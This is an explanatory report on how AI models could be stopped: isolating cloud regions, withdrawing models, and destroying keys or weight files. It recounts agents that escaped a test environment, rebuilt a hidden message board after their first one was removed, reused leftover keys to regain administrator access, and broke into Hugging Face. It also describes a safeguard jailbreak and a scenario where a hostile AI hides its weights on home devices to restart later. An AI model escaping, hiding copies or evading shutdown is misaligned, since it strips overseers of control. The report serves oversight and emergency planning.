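Someone who isolates Frankfurt could have any of four aims:

- to stop one piece of running work, such as an agent that is attacking other companies' systems
- to protect something local, such as customer records stored in the region
- to reduce the total computing capacity available to the model
- to make the model unavailable everywhere

Isolating a region can stop an agent running there or protect data stored there if it happens early enough. It reduces useful capacity only if the other regions are too busy to take over the work. It makes the model unavailable everywhere only if Frankfurt has the sole copy or runs something that every other site needs.

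### Stopping one agent

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. The program with access to the email account does the sending. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers, so they may also be in different regions:

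| What is in Frankfurt | Effect of isolating Frankfurt |
|---|---|
| The program and a deployment of the model | The agent can't reach anything outside, but may keep working on local systems |
| Only the program | The agent loses its model and stops, unless it can use another model in the region |
| Only a deployment of the model | The program calls a deployment in another region and continues |
| Only a tool the agent uses | The program may try again or find another tool |

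Even when both parts are in Frankfurt, someone can restart the program elsewhere, or a job queue can do it automatically. Isolating the region also can't undo what the agent has already done, which Perez calls "the blind spot of stop". The messages it sent, the orders it placed and the changes it made to records all remain.

Operators also have narrower tools than isolating a region. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

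Blocking an agent's credentials has a large advantage over cutting cables, because it can stop the agent in Virginia as well as in Frankfurt. It also avoids disrupting other customers. Isolating the region makes more sense when the operator can't tell which of thousands of agents is causing the problem, or suspects that an intruder controls the system that manages credentials.

### Protecting something local

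Suppose an intruder is copying the developer's 2 TB of weights out of Frankfurt at 1 Gbps, and the operator cuts the links after two hours. By then the intruder has:

10⁹ bits per second × 7,200 seconds ÷ 8 = 0.9 TB, or 45% of the model

If Frankfurt is isolated after an intruder with a stolen password has copied 45% of a model's files, the intruder doesn't have enough to run the model. But the same files are in Virginia and Singapore, and if the password works there too, the intruder can fetch the other 55% from one of them. Isolation better protects data that exists only in Frankfurt, such as a customer's unreplicated database.

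Isolating a region gives much less protection against a threat that is already inside it. An agent in the isolated region can still delete or alter any local data it can reach, and engineers elsewhere can no longer log in to stop it. The operator could better protect a hospital's records from such an agent by disconnecting the hospital's systems from the rest of the region.

Isolating a region also affects everyone else who uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same problem with cutting power to a data center that also does important non-AI work. It recommends keeping the two kinds of work in separate buildings, and describes unplugging only particular chips or servers. Doing this well in an emergency is an unsolved problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists isolating compromised components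 while keeping critical functions running among its open questions.

### Reducing capacity

Suppose Frankfurt has 25% of the chips that serve the model, and requests can move freely between regions. Let *u* be the share of the whole fleet's capacity in use before the cut, and *s* the share of capacity that the cut removes. The load on the remaining chips is then:

new load = u / (1 − s)

If the fleet was 70% busy, the new load is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. The other regions can absorb all of Frankfurt's work. If the fleet was 80% busy, the remaining chips can do only 75 units of work out of the 80 that customers want, so the operator has to drop 5 of the 80, or about 6%. In general, when *u* is larger than 1 − *s*:

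share of work dropped = 1 − (1 − s) / u

| Load before the cut | Load on the remaining chips | Work dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | None |
| 70% | 93% | None |
| 75% | 100% | None |
| 80% | 100% | 6% |
| 90% | 100% | 17% |

Users might still notice slower answers at 93% load. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time a request takes is proportional to 1 / (1 − load), so raising the load from 70% to 93% makes requests take 4.5 times as long. A large fleet can spread out bursts of requests, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.

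To halve the work done by a fleet at 70% load, a government would have to cut the fleet's capacity by 65%, leaving 35%. Isolating Frankfurt alone would cut it by far less.

In practice, some requests can't be moved to another region. If Frankfurt is the only site that may process certain European customers' data, isolating it stops their work even if half the chips in Virginia are idle. Load also varies over the day. A fleet that averages 70% of capacity may reach 90% in the afternoon, and the same cut would then drop a sixth of the work until demand fell. The operator could respond by renting more chips or moving some users to a smaller model.

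The operator also chooses which work to drop, and it may not be the work the government is worried about. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A fleet that serves millions of people could presumably run that many agents on a small part of its chips. If the operator dropped 6% of its work by limiting free users, such agents would keep all their computing power.

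Capacity cuts have more effect on a large training run, because it normally keeps its chips busy all the time and has no spare capacity to absorb the loss.

### Making a model unavailable everywhere

To make a model unavailable everywhere by isolation, someone has to cut off every site that has a replica. One missed site is enough for the attempt to fail. Suppose the attempt at each site succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* sites:

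probability that all the cuts succeed = pⁿ

This has the same form as the durability formula, but now the multiplication works against the person trying to remove the model:

| Sites with a replica | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

For a 90% chance of success at all 30 sites, the chance of success at each site, *p*, would have to be about 99.65%. An attempt at one site could fail because engineers overlooked a cable, the operator went to court, or the local government refused to help.

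The sites are unlikely to be equally difficult to cut off. If nine each have a 99% chance of being cut off and the tenth, in an uncooperative country, has a 20% chance, the chance of cutting off all ten is 0.99⁹ × 0.20, or about 18%. Nobody will cut off a site they don't know about, so one unknown site reduces the overall chance to zero, and an open-weight model almost certainly has such sites.

If the cuts are spread over several hours, an operator who opposes them, or an automatic system that nobody has switched off, can use the remaining sites to make new copies of the model.

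### A shared control system or a site that all others need

Independent attempts are a poor model for a company that controls all its deployments from one system. Suppose a single command to that system disables every site with probability *r*, and engineers cut the sites one by one if the command fails. Then:

probability of success = r + (1 − r)pⁿ

With *r* at 90%, *p* at 95% and 30 sites, the result is about 92%, compared with 21% for the separate cuts alone. Almost all of the improvement comes from the shared command. In June 2026, after a US government order, Anthropic used its central control to withdraw two models from all users without isolating any region.

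The formula assumes that whatever makes the command fail does not also make the separate cuts harder, but this may not hold. For instance, if an intruder has locked staff out of the control system, they may also be unable to log in at individual sites. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that safeguards that look separate can fail together when they rely on the same communications or institutions.

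Isolating one region can be far more effective when all the other sites depend on it. Suppose every deployment has to renew a digital key once an hour from a server in Virginia, and no other site can issue one. Isolating Virginia then stops the model everywhere within about an hour. If the chance of cutting off Virginia is 95%, the chance of stopping every copy is also 95%, whether there are three sites or thirty.

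Operators have good reasons to avoid this kind of dependency, since an accident in Virginia would also stop all their customers' work. Where the dependency exists, they may be able to start a replacement server elsewhere. An outsider would also have to know about it in advance. Governments could require such a dependency. Perez cites a 2024 proposal for chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their license key.

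### Is the fault in every copy?

An operator might isolate Frankfurt because the model there is behaving dangerously. Whether this removes the danger depends on the cause. If the fault is in the weights, every replica of that version has it, including those in Virginia that take over Frankfurt's requests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can all fail at once on the same inputs, which undermines the usual benefit of having spares.

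On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update with a fault of this kind to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too eager to please, and it encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Moving users to another region with the same update would not have helped. On April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

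A deployment can also go wrong while its weights stay the same. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the problem to a July 7 change to the surrounding code. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* says the company blamed an outdated line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and not the underlying model. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X without authorization two months earlier. Both explanations come from xAI, which could test them by running the same weights with the earlier instructions.

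Faults in the systems that serve models can be just as uneven. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, with different symptoms and at different rates on each platform (InfoQ, 2025). One, a routing bug, sent Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At its peak it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but no more than 0.18% of those on Amazon Bedrock. The mixed reports slowed diagnosis. The routing bug began on August 5, and Anthropic announced on September 12, in its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

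A responder can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Where the fault is | Which copies have it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as trained | Every replica of that version | The fault also appears in other regions, with the same instructions and data |
| Instructions | Every deployment that uses them | The fault disappears when the same weights run with the earlier instructions |
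| Data or an agent's memory | Every agent that reads it | The fault disappears when the responder removes the suspect files or notes |
| Stolen credentials | Every system that accepts them | Logs show actions that the model never requested |
| A tampered copy of the weights | That copy and any made from it | The file's fingerprint differs from the developer's record |

The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight gives a different result. Developers need to record a separate fingerprint for each compressed version, because compression changes the file. A matching file on disk doesn't prove that the weights already loaded on the chips are intact.

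Rare faults are hard to test for. If a fault appears in a fraction *f* of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

A responder needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts. A few dozen normal answers from Virginia would therefore be very weak evidence that the replicas there are safe.

### When the fault comes from both the model and its surroundings

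The attack on Hugging Face resulted from both the models and the setup they ran in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. While trying to solve their test tasks, agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

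The same weights can therefore look dangerous in one deployment and safe in another. If an agent misbehaved in one of every 10 attempts in the test environment, a hundredfold drop would reduce the rate to one in 1,000, and a responder would again need thousands of attempts to notice the problem. Comparing two regions is useful only if both run the model with the same instructions and tools.

OpenAI had already tried a local remedy before the break-in. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server for software packages and had also taken control of it. On July 5, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the weak points it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents built a new message board by a different method.

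OpenAI notes that these agents' model was being trained while an earlier board existed, so it may have learned the habit then and carried it in its weights. The agents could also have worked out the idea themselves from their surroundings. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's own aims and behavior, as of security.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Removing the first model would not have prevented this. The responders also had to clean the machines and replace the keys.

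### When isolation works best

Isolating one region works best for a model that exists at only one site, perhaps an unreleased research model. One successful cut, instead of thirty, then makes the model unavailable everywhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centers as relatively straightforward. This claim is most convincing when the responders know which data centers those are.

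Isolating Frankfurt can also work well against an agent whose run state exists only there, even if every region has a copy of the model, because a new agent elsewhere would have to start the task over.

Disconnecting a region can also help before responders know which agent is responsible or whether the fault is in the weights. The machines keep running, so investigators who travel to the site can examine their memory, whereas cutting the power would erase it and might damage the logs. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system may survive during containment, provided it can no longer operate freely. But he also requires responders to stop it from spreading globally, and isolating one region can't do that if the system already runs elsewhere.

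OpenAI's response in July gives an idea of how long an investigation can take. On July 20, it blocked the tests and initially cut off all outgoing network access for work in the affected research environment. By July 23, it had shut down the work that used that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 29, it found one more checkpoint in light use. Finding this last known checkpoint took nine days, even though OpenAI was searching its own systems for a model it had never released.

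### Copying before the cut

An agent or intruder may have copied the model elsewhere before anyone acts, and isolating Frankfurt would not affect that hidden copy. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

For a model that has only one home, this depends on a race. The cut comes in time if:

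time to detect the copying + time to cut the links < time to finish the copying

Copying the 2 TB of weights takes less than three minutes at 100 Gbps, which is too fast for any human response. At 100 megabits per second (Mbps), it takes 44 hours, so an operator who notices within a day can still stop the copy before it finishes. At 10 Mbps, it takes more than 18 days. Operators can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data can be sent to unfamiliar addresses. This is easier at a site that doesn't need to send weights anywhere than at one that regularly sends them to other regions.

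Detection was slow in the Hugging Face case. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containment on July 20. A steady 15 Mbps, slower than many home connections, would have been enough to copy 2 TB in those 12 days. With a limit of 10 Mbps, about 1.3 TB could have left, roughly two-thirds of the example model. The agents were trying to solve test tasks, so these figures illustrate only how much data could have been copied in the time available.

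OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On June 27, for example, an alert led responders to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

Better monitoring would shorten the delay, but current systems miss a lot. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios' article on kill switches. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these rates may not apply to ordinary incidents.

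A thief who gets all the weights out still needs about two dozen suitable chips to run the example model, which gives investigators some time to look for the copy. Records of outgoing traffic can show whether the 2 TB of weights could have left. They are much less useful for detecting an agent's notes, because 4 MB of notes would take about half a second to send at 64 Mbps and could easily pass for ordinary traffic. Those notes might be all the agent needs to continue with a replica already running in Virginia.

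## Can an operator disable every copy at once?

An operator that controls all its deployments can withdraw a named model, which means disabling it everywhere the operator serves it. This doesn't require disconnecting any networks. Anthropic withdrew two models on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing them, and restored both less than three weeks later.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

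The US government first tried persuasion. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spoke with Anthropic for hours on June 12, trying to get it to pull the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull it voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

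An export-control directive, which restricts who may receive sensitive technology, followed at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

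Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, even though the order did not require it to shut out Americans. Its other models stayed available, which shows that it could switch off models individually.

### How long did it take?

The most precise timing comes from a programmer's test of Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to call its models. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute until the model stopped answering. Two outage-tracking websites kept copies of the official notices. Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) has the one from AWS.

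| Eastern time, June 12 | Time since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | – | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | 3 hours 29 minutes | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | 3 hours 40 minutes | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two of Anthropic's apps |
| 9:26 pm | 4 hours 5 minutes | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | 4 hours 36 minutes | Willison's script gets its last answer |
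| 9:59 pm | 4 hours 38 minutes | The script's next request fails |

The API kept responding to Willison's requests for more than an hour after the status page announced the suspension, so the time of an announcement doesn't reliably show when a model stops. He tested only one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. For that account, the change itself took about a minute at most. Legal review, decisions and preparation probably took up most of the delay, although Anthropic hasn't published what happened during those hours.

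Even less is known about the three clouds:

| Service | Where customers could get Fable 5 | Evidence of when access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Virginia and Stockholm | AWS's notice at 9:26 pm, with no time for the actual cutoff |
| Microsoft Foundry | One region in Virginia and one in Sweden | No published time |
| Google Cloud | Model Garden, its catalog of models | No published time |

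The Amazon locations come from AWS's launch announcement and the Microsoft ones from Microsoft's page on Claude models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the model's launch on June 9 but not its withdrawal or return. Google presumably stopped offering the model too, since Anthropic promised on June 30 to re-enable access on all three clouds.

The slowest service determines how long a complete withdrawal takes:

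T = max(t_Anthropic, t_AWS, t_Microsoft, t_Google)

The whole withdrawal took at least 4 hours 38 minutes, based on a single account of when Anthropic's own API stopped responding. No other times are known. This is fast for a legal order that affected several companies, but copying the example model's 2 TB of weights at 1 Gbps takes only about 4.4 hours. An intruder who started when the order arrived could have finished before the API stopped responding.

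Companies that resell access lost it too. GitHub (2026), a platform for software developers, suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot assistant on June 12. The web host Netlify reported failing requests about 11 hours after the order, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, perhaps because it had removed Fable 5 from its service. The model was still unavailable everywhere, but anyone checking only the status label could have thought it was back.

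### One model with two names

Anthropic's launch post describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Many of those safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If Anthropic had withdrawn only Fable 5, approved customers could have kept using the same model through Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

Requests sent to one model name can also be answered by more than one model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

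An operator that withdraws a model by name therefore needs an accurate list of which names lead to which weights, and customers may need one too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises companies to check for aliases (other names for the same model), automatic routing, and outside platforms that might still send requests to the model.

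Once the names were settled, location mattered very little. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* also reported. That one request covered Virginia and Stockholm without isolating either region, so everything else there could keep running.

### The weights were still there

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, with cloud platforms to follow.

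AWS quickly got Fable 5 partly working on Bedrock. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, received an answer from the model at 2:50 am Eastern time on July 1. Requests through the US inference profile worked, but those through the global profile failed, with an internal error in Virginia and a data-retention error in Tokyo.

*Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), an announcement from the reseller Vercel, describes the returning Fable 5 as the same model that customers used from June 9 to June 12, with updated classifiers. Anthropic must therefore have kept the weights. Eighteen days is almost certainly too short to retrain such a model, and a second training run would produce different weights anyway.

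Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the new classifier detects the technique the Amazon researchers used and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities. Anyone who had the weights and ran them without the classifier would have the full ability.

The withdrawal doesn't seem to have reduced the number of places with a copy either. Bedrock listed Fable 5 in two regions before the withdrawal and in five when Classmethod checked on July 1: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. The US profile sends requests to the first three, so those almost certainly have the weights. AWS may have been preparing the expansion before June 12. It is unknown whether the clouds kept the weights loaded on chips during the suspension, but chips were scarce, so the clouds had good reason to use those chips for other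 models.

### From a closed endpoint to deleted files

Suppose the developer in the example wants to withdraw its trillion-parameter model from Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore. It has five main options, which the table lists from the easiest to undo to the most permanent:

| Measure | What it does | What remains | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing endpoints | The service refuses requests for the model | All replicas, stored and loaded | Yes, within minutes |
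| Removing routing | Requests no longer reach the machines that run it | All replicas | Yes, within minutes |
| Revoking access | Accounts and machines lose permission to use the weights | Stored replicas, and loaded ones until someone shuts them down | Yes, by restoring the permissions |
| Destroying encryption keys | Nobody can read the stored files any more | Unreadable files, loaded replicas and unencrypted copies | Only during a waiting period |
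| Deleting files | The storage service removes the stored weights | Loaded replicas, and often older versions and backups | Only while a recoverable copy remains |

An endpoint is an address to which customers' software sends requests. The error message in Willison's test named Fable 5 as unavailable and recommended Opus 4.8. Anthropic's service evidently still recognized the name and refused the request. Refusing a request doesn't require any change to the model's weights.

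An operator can get much the same result by setting a usage limit to zero. Microsoft's page on Claude models lists a limit of zero requests per minute for Fable 5 for pay-as-you-go customers, compared with 40 for Opus 4.8. The zero limit could be left over from the withdrawal, or Microsoft may have required customers to apply for access from the start.

After an operator closes an endpoint, the same model may still be reachable under another name. The operator can prevent this by removing routing, which means taking the machines that run the model off the lists that direct traffic to them. A program inside the operator's network that knows a machine's direct address might still be able to use that machine.

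An operator can also revoke access for the machines in Frankfurt, so that they can no longer read the weights file. Engineers still have to shut down the deployment, as they would after deleting the file. The revocation then prevents failover software from undoing the shutdown, because any replacement machines it starts can't load the model.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to an Axios article on kill switches.

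### Destroying the keys

Cloud storage services encrypt the files they hold. When a customer manages its own keys, the process usually works like this:

1. The storage service gets a fresh data key and encrypts the weights file with it.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside protected hardware.
3. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the file and discards the readable one.
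4. When a machine needs the weights, the key service decrypts the data key, provided the machine has permission, and the storage service uses it to decrypt the file.

If the developer destroys the master key, nobody can recover the data key or decrypt the file. A typical master key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so destroying 32 bytes makes a 2 TB file useless. Guessing the key is hopeless because a computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try all 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities. The realistic danger is that someone has another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

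The number of keys the developer has to destroy depends on how it set them up. An ordinary AWS key belongs to one region. When S3 copies an encrypted file from Virginia to Frankfurt, it decrypts the file and encrypts it again with a key in Frankfurt. AWS also offers multi-region keys, which have the same secret value in several regions, so data encrypted in one region can be decrypted in another.

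| Arrangement | Effect of destroying only the Frankfurt key | Keys to destroy to disable all three stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key in each region | Nobody can read the Frankfurt file, even if someone has copied it elsewhere | 3 |
| One multi-region key | Frankfurt can't decrypt the file, but Virginia and Singapore still can if they have a copy | The same key in all 3 regions |
| One key in Virginia that every region must use | There is no Frankfurt key to destroy | 1 |

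AWS manages a multi-region key separately in each region, so one command can't destroy it everywhere. Disabling the key in Frankfurt has no effect in Singapore, and AWS won't delete the original until the customer has deleted all its replicas. An operator who wants to stop a model everywhere will therefore find a multi-region key no easier to destroy than three separate keys. It is worse than separate keys for stopping a model in one region, because the secret value survives in the others.

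A single key in Virginia gives the developer the most control, but it has the same drawback as any dependency on one region. If an intruder destroys that key, the developer could lose all three stored copies.

AWS also delays the destruction of a key it generated, so that a mistaken or malicious order can be reversed. The customer chooses a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The key stops working as soon as the period starts, but the customer can cancel the deletion until it ends.

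If Anthropic had scheduled its keys for deletion on June 12 with a 30-day waiting period, it could have canceled the deletion when the government reversed its decision on June 30, and then restored the model. With a 7-day waiting period, the keys would have been gone by June 19, along with every stored copy that depended on them. The waiting period is a weakness for a government that wants a model gone for good, because anyone who controls the operator's account can cancel the deletion for at least a week.

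Like deleting the file, destroying the keys doesn't stop a deployment that is already running.

### Deleting the files

A deletion in one region may not reach the others. S3 can copy files between regions only if the customer has turned on versioning, which keeps older versions of each file. An ordinary deletion then adds a marker that hides the file without erasing it, and the customer can choose whether to replicate this marker to other regions. S3 never replicates the permanent deletion of a particular version, so a vandal who wipes the files in Virginia doesn't automatically wipe those in Frankfurt and Singapore. An operator that wants to erase every copy has to repeat the permanent deletion in each region. For a model of 100 files, this takes at least 300 permanent deletions across the three regions, plus those for any older versions.

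Azure's geo-redundant storage and Google's dual-region buckets treat the copies in two regions as one stored object, so a deletion reaches both. But both companies offer "soft delete", which keeps deleted files recoverable for a time. Google's default is seven days, and Azure customers can choose up to a year.

Backups can last longer. Google allows about six months for deleted data to disappear from all its systems, including backups that customers can't reach. A developer may also have its own backups, which last as long as it has decided to keep them.

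Write-protected storage can make deletion impossible for years. With S3's Object Lock in its strictest setting, nobody can delete a file before a chosen date, not even the account's owner. Companies use it to protect backups from criminals who encrypt or destroy data for ransom. A developer that had protected its weights this way could obey an order to delete them only by closing the whole AWS account and losing everything else in it.

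The last copy to expire determines when the model is gone. Suppose the developer orders the deletion of all its copies on the same day. A soft-deleted file remains for 7 days, a backup for 35 and a locked file for 365:

time until the last copy is gone = max(7, 35, 365) = 365 days

Destroying the keys can shorten this to a week. Object Lock protects the file but not the key, so the locked file would stay in storage for the rest of the year, but no one could read it. The backup would also be unreadable if it depends on one of the destroyed keys. Destroying keys can therefore be more thorough than deleting files, although it is usually ranked as less permanent. The most reliable approach is to do both and shut down every deployment.

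The developer also has to find all the copies. OpenAI's nine-day search for the last known checkpoint in July suggests that finding them can take longer than deleting them.

### What an operator can't switch off

All of these measures require an operator that is willing to act. On June 12, Anthropic turned down the government's requests but complied within hours of receiving a legal order, while publicly disagreeing. Because Anthropic accepts US law, its compliance is little evidence of what would happen with an operator that ignores an order, or one in a country that tells it to keep the model running. Where a cloud provider runs the copies, as AWS does on Bedrock, the provider has to cooperate as well.

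The operator must also have control of its own systems. Someone who has taken over its administrator accounts can reopen endpoints, restore permissions or cancel the destruction of a key. If the operator suspects a takeover, it needs a way to shut down the copies without those accounts, such as having staff on site who can turn off the machines.

Internal use can continue after customers lose access. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees were still allowed to use both models. The company hasn't disclosed whether they did, but somebody probably ran the model during the suspension. Anthropic developed the new classifier in those weeks and reported that it blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The company also described what the model might reveal in the remaining cases, which would be hard to know without running it.

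Withdrawing a model has no effect on copies outside the operator's systems. A thief with decrypted weights doesn't need Anthropic's endpoints or keys, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Other models may also have the ability that caused concern. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary. If the results are right, anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers did could have used another model throughout the 18 days.

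## Do emergency plans and laws account for the copies?

Emergency plans also have to cover cases where an operator has lost control of its systems or doesn't know about every copy of a model, and so can't withdraw it. Most of the plans published since 2025 deal with chips, networks and data centers, and contain much less about how many copies of a model exist or who has them.

### Three classes of response

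Gruetzemacher divides responses to a loss of control into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt. Applied to the model in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, they work out like this:

| Class | Typical measures | Effect on the example model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating a system or at most one data center | Copies in the other regions keep running |
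| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, disrupting networks | The model stops if authorities reach all three regions |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production over wide areas | Even copies that nobody has found stop, while their power is off |

He expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1. He reasons that if shutting down one data center isn't enough, the incident probably involves many cooperating agents or widely scattered copies, so responders are unlikely to need to shut down only two or three. That is plausible for a model sold on several clouds, but less plausible for an unreleased model with one backup in another region, where responders would need to shut down exactly two sites.

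A cooperative operator can also avoid the jump by withdrawing the model. Withdrawal doesn't restrict any infrastructure, so it fits best in Class 0, yet it reaches more copies than shutting down a cloud region. Gruetzemacher's classes rank measures by the damage they do, and he argues that a measure makes sense only when the incident does about as much damage as the measure itself. Each extra region that responders have to shut down therefore increases the damage needed to justify acting, while withdrawing a model does about the same damage whether it runs in three regions or thirty.

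For accidents, such as agents setting one another off faster than people can follow, his plan recommends automatic circuit breakers that disconnect the system even if the breakers fail. Against an AI that resists control, he recommends deliberate steps that need approval at progressively higher levels and stay in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

A circuit breaker has to act on every deployment of a model, because disconnecting only Frankfurt could trigger failover and send the work to Virginia. It also has to act quickly, since the manufacturer's agent in the earlier example needed only five minutes to start again in another region. OpenAI's new procedure, as Axios describes it, requires staff who receive an alarm about an agent to pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

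### Data centers or home computers?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for AI systems confined to data centers. In its optimistic scenario, a rogue AI has spread to a few data centers that authorities can easily find. In its pessimistic scenario, many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker has taken over, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

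Even the optimistic scenario requires success at every site. If the chance of success were 95% at each of 30 sites, all 30 would succeed only about one time in five. Switching off a building can fairly be called "straightforward" when the authorities know its location and owner.

Gruetzemacher gives more attention to the pessimistic scenario, in which a hostile AI might split its weights among many people's devices before responders act and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. The program would restart the model when it detected that the emergency measures were ending. He concedes that a model spread out in this way might be extremely slow.

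The numbers support that concession for large models. If each device has 8 GB of free space, one copy of the example model's 2 TB of weights fits on 250 devices. Suppose each device holds one slice of the model, the slices have to work one after another, and passing results to the next device takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes:

250 × 0.05 seconds = 12.5 seconds

A 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half hours, even if the calculations took no time and nobody switched off a device. A large model is therefore impractical to run on home devices, though they are a good place to hide it. But a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a single good home computer, because its weights take up only 16 GB.

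The two works disagree more about which situation responders should prepare for than about how shutdown works. The situation depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs, whether its weights are already public, and how long it has been loose before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet set up spare copies.

For an AI that has already spread around the world, he cites a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, which examines three kinds of last resort:

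- shutting down the internet
- disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere
- releasing specialized AI programs, either to hunt down the rogue AI or to multiply and use up the computing resources it needs

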